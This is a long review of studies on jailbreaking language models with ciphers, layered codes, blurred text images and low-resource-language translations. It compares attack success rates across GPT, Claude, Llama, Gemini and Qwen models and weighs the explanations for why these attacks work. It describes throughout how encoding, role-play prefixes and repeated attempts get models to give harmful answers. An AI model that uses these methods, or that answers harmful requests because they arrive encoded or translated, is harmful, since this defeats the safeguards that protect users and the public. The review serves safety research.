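GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request and complied with only 10%. It decoded ROT13 and word substitution almost as well, but complied with 24% and 40%. Since it decoded nearly all the requests in all three codes, the differences in compliance must come mainly from refusal. Handa and colleagues think developers had added the well-known codes to their safety training by then. That would fit the mismatch explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published data to confirm it.

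Base64 jailbreaks succeeded most often on the two models in the middle of the capability range. Llama 8B couldn't decode the requests and gave harmful replies 16% of the time. Llama 70B and Gemini decoded most requests and gave harmful replies 44% and 46% of the time, while GPT-4o decoded all of them and did so 10% of the time. Because the four models come from three companies, these results only suggest that jailbreak success rises and then falls with capability.

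The models differed much less in how well they decoded word substitution, and even the smallest was 90% accurate. The attack worked on 88% of requests to Llama 8B and 54% of requests to Llama 70B. Handa and colleagues concluded that when two models decode a code about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer. They made the same comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o, which they assumed to be the larger model.

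Llama 8B gave harmful replies to 66% of the requests in plain English with a nudge, and the code added only 22 percentage points. Its 88% rate with the code therefore mostly reflects how easy it was to persuade in any form it could read. The code added 6 points for Llama 70B. It made the most difference to the two models that refused reliably in English, adding 58 points for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. For both Llama models, several of the harder codes drew fewer harmful replies than using no code.

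The models differed more when a second simple code was added on top of word substitution. This raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 40% to 78%, and GPT-4o still decoded 92% of the requests. The same combination lowered the success rate against the other three models, which could decode almost none of the requests. Adding the second code therefore changed GPT-4o from the safest of the four models to the most exposed. This is the study's strongest evidence for the idea that capability creates new weaknesses.

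Adding a second code on top of word substitution didn't help attackers on GPT-4o when the model struggled to read the second code. GPT-4o decoded 14% of the requests with one such code and 26% with another. Attack success rates were 42% and 30%, respectively, about the same as or lower than with word substitution alone.

### More harmful replies than decoded requests

In several cases in the table, a model gave harmful replies to more requests than it decoded correctly. Gemini decoded 8% of the requests with reversed words (four requests) but gave harmful replies to 66% (33 requests), so at least 29 of those replies were to requests it hadn't decoded correctly. The gap was even larger for Llama 8B on text that replaces some letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. It decoded 6% of those requests and gave harmful replies to 72%.

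Partial decoding probably explains a good deal of this, since a model can often answer a request after recovering only its gist. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often decoded part of a sentence and inferred the rest. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini decoded ordinary sentences more often than strings of random characters, by about 23 percentage points on average, which suggests that they rely partly on guessing likely words.

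Errors by the judge are another likely cause. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labeled each reply as safe or unsafe, and the published judging prompt contains the reply but not the original request. If a model misread a request and wrote something objectionable on a different subject, its reply would count as a successful attack. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, such a reply would be labeled unclear. The judge can also miss a harmful reply that looks innocent without the request.

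The nudges may also have contributed. Some specified how the answer should begin, which could hint at the topic even if the model couldn't read the request.

This makes the low decoding rates hard to interpret. When the attack success rate is 32% but the decoding rate is 0% or 2%, the model may have understood the gist, the judge may have been wrong, or both. Cases where decoding is near 100% are more informative, because the model clearly could read the request and the remaining question is whether it refused.

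### Differences in safety training

None of these studies compared models that differed only in capability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This makes Wei and colleagues' Base64 results more convincing, because the model with stronger safety training gave more harmful answers. It makes their role-play results less convincing, because GPT-4's better resistance might come from its greater capability, the extra training, or both.

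Developers differ even more from one another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports an overall attack success rate of 62.0% on Mistral 7B and 18.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, two models of nearly the same size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a negligible correlation of 0.11 between size and average attack success among small models. Both studies used a range of jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence about codes in particular. But they show that in a sample of three or four models, a difference between two companies' training could easily be mistaken for an effect of capability.

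Handa and colleagues' test of two sizes of Llama is the closest to a controlled comparison here. On word substitution, the 8B model gave harmful replies to 44 of the 50 requests and the 70B model to 27, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the two models didn't have identical safety training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model.

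## Experiments that make the code harder step by step

A fixed code such as Base64 tests each model at only one level of difficulty, and that level differs between models. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 and GPT-4o decoded it easily, so a difference in their attack success rates could come from decoding ability, safety training or both.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing the same model on a code that they make harder in steps, so that the code changes while the safety training stays the same. If they also generate their codes at random, developers can't have trained the model to refuse requests in those exact codes, as they may have done with Base64.

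In the formula for success, a harder code lowers the chance of decoding. If the mismatch explanation is right, it also makes a refusal less likely, because the text looks less like anything in safety training. Attacks should rarely succeed with very easy codes, which the model decodes and refuses, or with very hard ones, which it can't decode. They should work best in between, and attacks on a more capable model should work best with a harder code.

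### Letter mappings with adjustable difficulty

Huang, Li and Tang (2024) tested this in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* using invented bijections, which are one-to-one codes where each symbol stands for exactly one letter. They set the difficulty mainly by choosing how many letters change, as in this harmless example.

| Letters changed in the alphabet | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | `How do I boil an egg?` |
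| 2 | `Hew de I beil an ogg?` |
| 8 | `Hew de N gena li obb?` |
| 26 | `Qmc xm F tmfu zk rpp?` |

Some versions replaced letters with numbers, which was harder for the smaller models. Each prompt included an explanation of the mapping, worked examples and a request to reply in the same code.

Huang and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it was helpful, detailed and specific. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify the replies, then checked every one marked as harmful and removed a substantial number of false positives. They didn't check the replies marked as safe, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

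The most detailed tests used two small models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. As the code changed more letters, the attack success rate rose and then fell to zero. When only a few letters changed, the models could use the code, and attacks often failed because the models refused. As more letters changed, refusals dropped to zero, but attacks increasingly failed because the replies were incoherent or unhelpful.

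The researchers also encoded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, in the same ways. Accuracy fell steadily as more letters changed. The drop measures how much the code hurts performance on ordinary questions, but it doesn't separate misreading a question from reading it correctly and reasoning about it less well. More capable models may lose less accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues found with Claude.

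Huang and colleagues plotted attack success against MMLU accuracy and found that, for the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, success rose and then fell as accuracy increased. But attacks on Google's Gemini models kept working better as the code got easier. Perhaps even a few changed letters were enough to stop these models refusing, in which case an easier code would only make their answers clearer. Or the models may have answered many of the requests even when written in plain English.

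### Whether stronger models peak higher

Huang and colleagues concluded that the most capable model in each family had the highest peak success rate. They tested 35 requests with six attempts at each, so a single request could change a rate by almost three percentage points.

They also tested five models on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, using a code chosen to suit each model. An attack counted as successful if at least one attempt got a harmful answer.

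| Model | Attempts allowed per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% |

These results don't support the claim consistently. GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, but its rate was five points lower even though the researchers allowed four more attempts. Claude 3 Opus was the most capable of the original Claude 3 models, but its rate was lower than that of Haiku, the smallest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the claim, but it belongs to a later generation and probably had different safety training.

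Most of these gaps are also small. With 320 requests per model, chance could easily produce a difference of four or five points. The eight-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus is less likely to be due to chance.

Two other results from the study are more favorable to the claim. On a different set of 50 requests, attacks on Opus reached a 94% success rate within six attempts, while attacks on Haiku reached 92% within 21. When the researchers tried each HarmBench request once, using one fixed mapping per model, the success rates were 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.8% for Opus and 39.1% for Haiku. The order matches the models' capability, though the gap between Opus and Haiku is again small. These rates are probably higher than a typical mapping would give, because the researchers picked mappings that had already worked on an especially harmful request.

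The larger models may also have higher peaks than the study found, because Huang and colleagues ran their widest searches for effective codes only on the cheaper models to save money.

### How repeated attempts inflate a rate

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with repeated attempts, even when the rate per attempt is low.

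| Chance per attempt | 6 attempts | 20 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 99% |

A model that fails 5% of the time looks almost as exposed after 40 attempts as one that fails 10% of the time does after 20. So the HarmBench figures for the GPT and Claude models aren't directly comparable with each other, or with the 34% that Wei and colleagues got from GPT-4 with one Base64 prompt per request.

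Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed that repeating requests can greatly increase the share that get a harmful reply, even without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in an earlier study that sent the same requests once. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, which helps explain why even the 31% figure was so high.

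Trying several codes has a similar effect. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried nine ciphers separately on OpenAI's o4-mini, using 1,583 requests. Each cipher worked on between 15% and 27% of the requests, but for 81% of the requests, at least one of the nine worked.

Some requests are much harder than others, so the formula tends to overstate the benefit of more attempts. In a test that Huang and colleagues ran mainly to study filters, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a filter succeeded on 73.8% of the HarmBench requests within six attempts. If every request were equally hard, that would mean a 20% chance per attempt and a success rate of about 99% after 20 attempts, but the actual rate after 20 was 86.3%.

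A rate based on many attempts is still useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could get, at least if the attacker can easily retry and the provider doesn't block the account. It is much less useful for estimating how often a model fails on a single attempt.

### Computational overload

Huang and colleagues think computational overload explains their results better than mismatched generalization does. To reply in a code, a model has to decode the request, work out an answer, encode that answer and judge whether the request is harmful. They propose that a harder code takes up more of the model's limited computation, leaving less for the other tasks, including judging harm.

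If the mismatch explanation is right, an easy code could work as well as a hard one, provided it was unfamiliar. If overload is the cause, the model fails to refuse because the code is difficult, and it should refuse again when decoding gets easier. The letter mappings can't distinguish between these explanations, because changing more letters makes text both harder to read and less like the English in safety training. The fall in MMLU accuracy can't either, since a model that misread the questions would also score worse.

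The table gives some tests and the result each explanation predicts for a model that can read the request.

| Test | Mismatched generalization | Computational overload |
|---|---|---|
| An easy code that safety training didn't cover | Harmful answers | Refusals |
| A plain-English request combined with a demanding harmless task | Refusals | Harmful answers |
| A hard code that safety training did cover | Refusals | Harmful answers, unless training made the code easier to read |
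| A hard code that the model writes out in plain English before replying | Refusals | Refusals |

Word substitution comes close to the first test. In Handa and colleagues' study, GPT-4o read word-substituted text almost perfectly but still complied with harmful requests far more often than when they were in plain English. Overload doesn't explain this result well. The test is imperfect because GPT-4o's safety training may have covered similar codes.

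Zhang and colleagues ran a control that also bears on overload. The prompt announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it, but the request was in plain text. For two of their four small models, these instructions accounted for most of the lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Overload from decoding can't explain that loss, because there was nothing to decode. For a third model, the altered characters accounted for most of the loss. However, the main problem in this study was that models refused too many harmless requests, so it doesn't directly explain why other models answer harmful ones.

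The last test in the table can't distinguish the explanations at all. When Bin Safi had small models decode requests before answering, up to 79% of the lost refusals came back. Decoding first makes the request look familiar, and it also means the model has finished decoding before it has to judge the request. Either change could bring back refusals.

### Reasoning on and off

Nguyen and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same set of requests with its written reasoning turned on and off. This comes closer to a controlled test of capability than comparing two different models does, though Anthropic may have trained refusals differently for the two modes.

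The researchers varied the difficulty by layering one to six ciphers on each request, and measured how often the model recovered the original text. In both modes, as the number of layers increased, the model generally recovered the text less often, while the attack success rate rose and then fell.

Reasoning helped Claude resist attacks that used a single layer of cipher, but it made attacks with two or more layers more successful. The peak success rate rose above 65%, and it occurred at three layers instead of two.

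In the main test, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% with one layer to 53.6% with two. Claude recovered nearly the same share of requests in both cases (98% and 99%), so the rise must have come mostly from fewer refusals rather than from better decoding.

Some of the rise probably reflects how the researchers chose the requests. They selected 125 that o4-mini had refused under every single-layer cipher they tried, and Claude was likely to refuse many of the same ones. This would make a single layer look less effective than it would be on typical requests. The prompts also presented the requests as part of a work of fiction, so competing objectives may have contributed to the success rates.

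The shift in the peak fits both explanations. Reasoning could give Claude more capacity to judge harm while it decodes, so that only harder codes would overload it. It could also let Claude read codes it couldn't read before.

Another result is harder to explain by overload alone. Nguyen and colleagues changed the layout of the prompt to make the encoded text easier to work with, and the success rate rose from 1.6% to 19.8% with one layer and from 53.6% to 64.2% with two. If overload had caused the harmful answers, the change should have led to more refusals. But the new layout may not have made decoding much easier, since recovery improved by about one percentage point with one layer and fell by about four with two.

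### Newer models and blurred text

Newer models show a similar pattern with letter codes. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that recent models refused requests in easy codes but refused less reliably once the codes passed a level of difficulty that varied by model. Older and smaller models produced gibberish. He used only five samples per test and turned reasoning off.

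A larger experiment used images instead of codes. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) turned 770 harmful requests into pictures of text and lowered the resolution in steps, making the text harder to read without changing the wording. It tested ten models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

The attack worked best at intermediate resolutions. At the lowest resolutions, the models couldn't read the text and gave almost no harmful answers. At the highest, they read it almost perfectly and generally gave harmful answers about as rarely as they did when the requests were typed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers to typed requests, but it gave harmful answers to 42.9% of requests at the resolution where the attack worked best on it, where it could still transcribe 92% of the characters correctly.

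Here too, more capable models didn't consistently have higher peaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 40.8%, about the same as the larger Sonnet 4.5. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL peaked at 86.2%, while the 235-billion-parameter version peaked at 67.4%. The larger Qwen model did peak on a blurrier image, as one would expect if it could read less legible text.

Most of the effect depended on role play, which Song and colleagues added to every request in the main test. Without it, the larger Qwen model still answered more requests in blurred images (11.7%) than in clear images (3.1%) or typed text (none).

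Song and colleagues also favor overload as the explanation, and they tested it in several ways. A blurred image is smaller and gives the model fewer tokens to process, which might have caused the problem, so in one test they added blank space until the blurred images were as large as the clear ones. The larger Qwen model's rate rose only from 67.4% to 69.4%. How hard the text is to read seems to matter more than the size of the input.

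They then looked at the internal activity of an open model, which processes its input in a series of layers. Signs that a request was harmful appeared in early layers for clear images but only in later layers for blurred ones. This fits the idea that hard-to-read text delays the recognition of harm, though a delay doesn't prove that the model ran short of computation.

Finally, they told models to transcribe the image, check the transcription for harm and only then respond. This cut the larger Qwen model's rate from about 67% to 4%, and the three models they checked refused none of 300 harmless document tasks. The larger Qwen model could therefore recognize most of these requests as harmful when it took the steps in order. But overload may not have caused the earlier failures, because transcription also turns the image into familiar typed text, and the instruction to check for harm may account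 for much of the drop. Repeating the test with the harm check but no transcription would show how much the instruction contributed.

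## Tests in languages with little training data

Researchers can make a cipher harder by changing more letters, but they can't adjust the difficulty of a human language this way. Translating a request from English into Zulu simultaneously changes how well the model understands it, how much safety training covered its language, and how much of its original meaning remains. The early studies measured the combined effect of these changes, mostly on OpenAI's models from 2023.

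### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach ran the best-known of these tests in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages, and sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with no other jailbreak. They translated the replies back into English and labeled each one as answered, refused or unclear, following Wei and colleagues.

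The table shows ten of the thirteen results, counting English. The last four languages are the ones that the researchers classed as low-resource.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Mandarin | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Thai | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
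| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |

GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu, but it refused only 5% of the Hmong requests. For two thirds of them, it neither answered nor refused, and often just named the language or translated the request into English. When it clearly did one or the other, it answered 86% of the requests in Hmong, 76% in Zulu and 49% in Scots Gaelic. A model that understood Hmong better but refused no more often would have given many more harmful answers.

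In some of the unclear replies, GPT-4 had misread the request. For example, it sometimes took a request for a computer script to mean the script of a play. Google Translate may have introduced that error, but Yong and colleagues didn't investigate how often the translation was at fault. They wrote that they had shown how the jailbreak works but not why.

Yong and colleagues also tried Base64 on the same 520 requests, and it worked on one. That spring, Wei and colleagues had used Base64 to get answers from GPT-4 to 34% of their requests. The two sets of requests differ, but Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against Base64 in the meantime. That would mean OpenAI

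protected against a well-known code before it protected against Zulu, a language with millions of speakers.

### What the 79% counts

Other papers usually cite this study for its 79% success rate, which counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages. On average, a single language worked on 35% of requests. If success in each language were independent of the others, at least one of the four would work on 84% of requests, so 79% is about what repeated attempts would produce.

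The equivalent figures were 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, instead compares the 79% with rates of under 15% for individual high-resource languages. The gap between low- and high-resource languages is still large in a fair comparison, at 79% against 11% for four languages together, or 16–53% against 1–7% for one.

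### The Scots Gaelic replies

As in Wei and colleagues' study, a reply counted as an answer even if it was useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) checked one published success in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It was a request for dangerous instructions in Scots Gaelic, and the original paper had printed only the start of the reply. They sent the same translated request to the same version of GPT-4 and read three replies in full. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information. They were mostly generic project advice, and parts made no sense.

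This was a single request, so we can't tell how many of the other Scots Gaelic answers (about 220) also lacked useful content. The rerun supports part of the original finding, because GPT-4 complied all three times. It lowers the estimate for usefulness in the formula for success but doesn't change the estimate for non-refusal.

Yong and colleagues had noticed something similar. Answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those from a popular English role-play jailbreak, and they suspected that GPT-4 wrote better in English. Souly and colleagues then designed a scoring method that takes usefulness into account.

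### Accidental and deliberate users

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two situations in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. In the accidental situation, the model received only the translated request, as it would from an ordinary speaker of the language. In the deliberate situation, the researchers placed a popular English role-play jailbreak before the translated request to simulate intentional misuse.

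The study used 315 requests, most of them from Anthropic's published red-teaming conversations, which native speakers translated into nine languages. It tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Google Translate put the replies into English, and GPT-4 then labelled them. In a smaller test, GPT-4's labels agreed well with human ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies in the accidental case, with the percentage of invalid replies (off topic or not natural language) in brackets.

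| Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 (0) | 1.0 (0) |
| Chinese | 2.2 (0) | 3.5 (0) |
| Italian | 2.9 (0.3) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Vietnamese | 7.9 (1.3) | 4.8 (1.0) |
| Arabic | 6.0 (0.3) | 3.5 (1.3) |
| Korean | 9.8 (1.6) | 3.8 (0.6) |
| Thai | 18.1 (2.5) | 5.1 (1.0) |
| Bengali | 28.3 (8.3) | 12.7 (4.1) |
| Swahili | 7.9 (0.3) | 6.4 (1.6) |
| Javanese | 8.6 (11.4) | 11.4 (13.3) |
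| Average without English | 10.19 (2.89) | 5.96 (2.57) |

GPT-4, the more capable model, gave unsafe replies a little over half as often as ChatGPT, which counts against any simple rule that more capable models are more exposed. It was safer in seven of the nine languages. It gave more unsafe replies in Chinese, by four requests, and in Javanese, by nine, but chance could account for both differences. Better comprehension doesn't explain the Javanese result, because GPT-4 gave slightly more invalid replies than ChatGPT.

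The invalid column helps explain why GPT-4, the more capable model, wasn't more exposed here. ChatGPT already gave a meaningful reply to 97% of the requests, so there were few that only GPT-4 could understand.

Vicuna, a much weaker open model without safety tuning, gave unsafe replies to 57% of the requests in English but only 23% in Bengali, because it understood Bengali poorly. Only 2% of its Bengali replies were safe, and the other 75% were invalid.

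Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content by accident. That figure is the ratio of the average rates for their low- and high-resource groups, and it applies only to people who send requests like these, which most people never do. Rates also varied a lot within the groups, and ChatGPT's rate was the same in Swahili (classed as low-resource) as in Vietnamese (classed as high-resource).

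The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Both tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got 13% in Bengali and about 3% in Chinese. Deng and colleagues didn't include Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where the other study found far higher rates.

In the deliberate case, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English was 80.92% and GPT-4's was 40.71%. Most of the unsafe output came from the role-play prompt, which in English produced rates of 72.06% for ChatGPT and 28.25% for GPT-4. Using another language added 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4, and it hardly mattered whether the language was common or rare.

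The researchers also translated the role-play prompt itself into each language. ChatGPT's average fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. They think the model did not fully understand the translated prompt. Poor understanding of a language can therefore keep a model from following a jailbreak, as well as from recognizing a harmful request.

### Single requests in 2026

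In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski reported tests of seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiZulu and isiXhosa. The models were already old by then and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or early 2025.

The researchers machine-translated existing requests and kept only those whose translations scored more than one standard deviation above the language's average on three measures of quality. That left 47 single requests and 55 longer conversations. This strict selection keeps out bad translations, but it probably favors short, simply worded requests.

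The single requests rarely produced harmful replies. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model whose rate exceeded 10% in any language. It gave harmful replies to 17.4% of the isiZulu requests (about eight) and 13.0% of the Kiswahili ones (about six). Every model had its lowest rate in English. Harmful reply rates didn't differ significantly between languages (p = 0.089), although a test this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

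Marx and Dunaiski took this as evidence of a steep fall since 2023, when, they wrote, Deng and colleagues had found a harmful response rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kiswahili. The detailed results in the 2023 paper show that this figure comes from the deliberate case, which added the English role-play prompt that Marx and Dunaiski did not use. Without that prompt, the 2023 rates were 7.94% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6.35% for GPT-4, so these results show no fall in Kiswahili.

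*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) repeats the mistake, citing the same 83% as the starting point for its argument that AI companies have patched the weakness that was easy to measure.

The evidence of a fall is stronger for Zulu. GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests in 2023, while none of the seven later models exceeded 17.4%. The studies used different requests and labels, but those differences probably don't explain a drop that large.

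Single translated requests still work on some open models. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested three open models with plain harmful questions in Indian languages. It reports attack success rates above 60% in Marathi and Punjabi for a Llama model, compared with 27% in English.

### Conversations and native speakers

Longer conversations worked far more often, including in English. Marx and Dunaiski took conversations from a public collection in which human testers had already jailbroken a model in English, and replayed the user's side of each one. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful replies in 52.7% of the English conversations and GPT-4o-mini in 83.6%. High rates are to be expected, because the conversations were collected for having already worked.

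Translation generally made these conversations less effective. Success rates ranged from 60.0% to 78.2% across the seven models in Afrikaans, from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili, and from 21.8% to 58.2% in both isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models produced more unrelated text and gibberish in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the lower rates in those two languages seem to come from confusion, much as with a cipher that is too hard.

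Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to poor translation. Jailbreak success correlated strongly with translation quality, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the measure. But Google Translate and chatbots both do worse in languages with little text online, so a model might struggle with isiXhosa even if the translation were perfect. A correlation across four languages can't show whether poor translation or the model's own weakness in the language caused the result.

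They then asked native speakers to improve the translated opening message and continue the conversation themselves with three of the models, adapting to each model's replies. The table shows average success rates.

| Language | Replayed conversations | Native speakers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
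| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

The researchers concluded that poor translation had made the replayed conversations in isiZulu and isiXhosa less effective. The English row makes that doubtful, because people raised the rate by more in English, which needed no translation, than in either of those languages. Most or all of the gain could come from people adapting to the model's replies.

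The samples are also small. The breakdown by model uses only 9 to 26 conversations per language, and only one person tested Kiswahili. Results varied between people, from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers. The speakers decided for themselves whether a conversation had become harmful, so some of that variation may reflect differences in their judgment.

### Newer models in seven African languages

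*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Kiswahili, Yorùbá and isiXhosa. Two translators per language corrected the machine translations. The researchers sorted replies into jailbroken, refused and deflected. The deflected category is roughly the same as the unclear category.

The table gives average percentages for some of the commercial models.

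| Model | Jailbroken, English | Jailbroken, African languages | Refused, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 17.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 83.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok 3 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 45.8 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 78.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 |

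The three OpenAI models fit the formula for a jailbreak's success. If deflection means that the model didn't understand, GPT-3.5 understood 56% of the requests in African languages and GPT-5.2 understood 92%, or 1.7 times as many. The share of understood requests that they answered fell from 68% to 10%, a factor of nearly 7. This drop far outweighed the gain in understanding, so the newer model was safer overall.

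The test may understate GPT-5.2's improvement because the researchers had filtered one source of the requests to remove those GPT-5.2 easily refused.

However, the gap between English and African languages grew. GPT-3.5 was about equally easy to jailbreak in both, while GPT-5.2 was 1.6 times as easy to jailbreak in the African languages as in English. The older model's poor understanding of the African languages had hidden a difference in how often it refused. OpenAI then reduced harmful answers in all the languages, but by more in English.

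Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, is the clearest exception to these encouraging results. Its rate more than doubled, from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages. It also deflected nearly a quarter of the requests, so better understanding alone could raise the rate further.

Deflection doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the request, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the requests in English, a language it certainly understands. It may often have given a harmless response instead of refusing outright.

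### Is pretraining to blame?

If a model's pretraining data contained little Hausa, it may understand a Hausa request well enough to answer but not well enough to recognize it as harmful. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, most of the studies they reviewed trace the problem to pretraining in some way. The most direct evidence comes from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which compared the same model before and after safety training.

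They first tested GPT-4 and found harmful rates of 0–2% in nine high-resource languages and 25–38% in nine low-resource ones. These rates exclude irrelevant replies from the total, so they are higher than most other studies' counting rules would give. In Igbo, for example, the rate falls from 38% to about 27% when all replies are counted.

They then translated Anthropic's public safety data into several languages, so that each language had the same examples, and trained Llama 2 7B on all the languages together. The table shows the average rates of harmful responses in five high-resource and five low-resource languages.

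| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Trained on the balanced safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Then also trained with rewards | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |
| Extra multilingual pretraining, then the balanced examples | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 |

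Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared when safety training worked better in the high-resource ones. This closely matches mismatched generalization, except that the safety training did cover the low-resource languages and still didn't work well in them. Training in a single low-resource language didn't help in that language or in any other.

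Shen and colleagues concluded that the shortage of pretraining text was the likely root cause. As support, they trained a separate reward model to score replies. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance. *MPO* (2025) likewise reports that newer small models separate safe from unsafe answers less clearly in lower-resource languages.

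But their test of extra pretraining doesn't support the conclusion well. They used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained further on multilingual text, including low-resource languages. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap stayed the same. Perhaps there was too little extra text to matter.

Poor translation is another possible cause. The languages had equal amounts of safety data, but a small translation system produced all the non-English training examples, and it was probably less accurate in Kamba or Hausa than in French.

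Aziz and colleagues found that models often recognize harmful requests in low-resource languages but don't refuse them, which also complicates the pretraining account. The models they tested were newer than Llama 2 and had probably seen more text in those languages. Older models may have failed to refuse mainly because of limited pretraining in these languages, while some newer ones may fail mainly because recognizing a harmful request doesn't reliably lead them to refuse it.

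In languages with plenty of training data, attacks can succeed about as often as in English. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports success rates of 11.3% in US English and 11.4% in Mexican Spanish for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, attacks worked less often in Spanish (11.2%) than in English (18.1%). But Spanish is common in both pretraining text and safety data, so these results can't show which of the two matters more.

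### Is there too little safety data?

Public data for AI safety is scarce outside English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was widening. Even widely used languages other than English received little attention, according to the summary of the survey in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026).

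The figures for individual languages are often worse than the totals suggest. Onuoha and colleagues checked 21 safety resources for material in Hausa, Swahili or French. They found nothing written by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Some text that its makers described as written by native speakers had been machine-translated from English.

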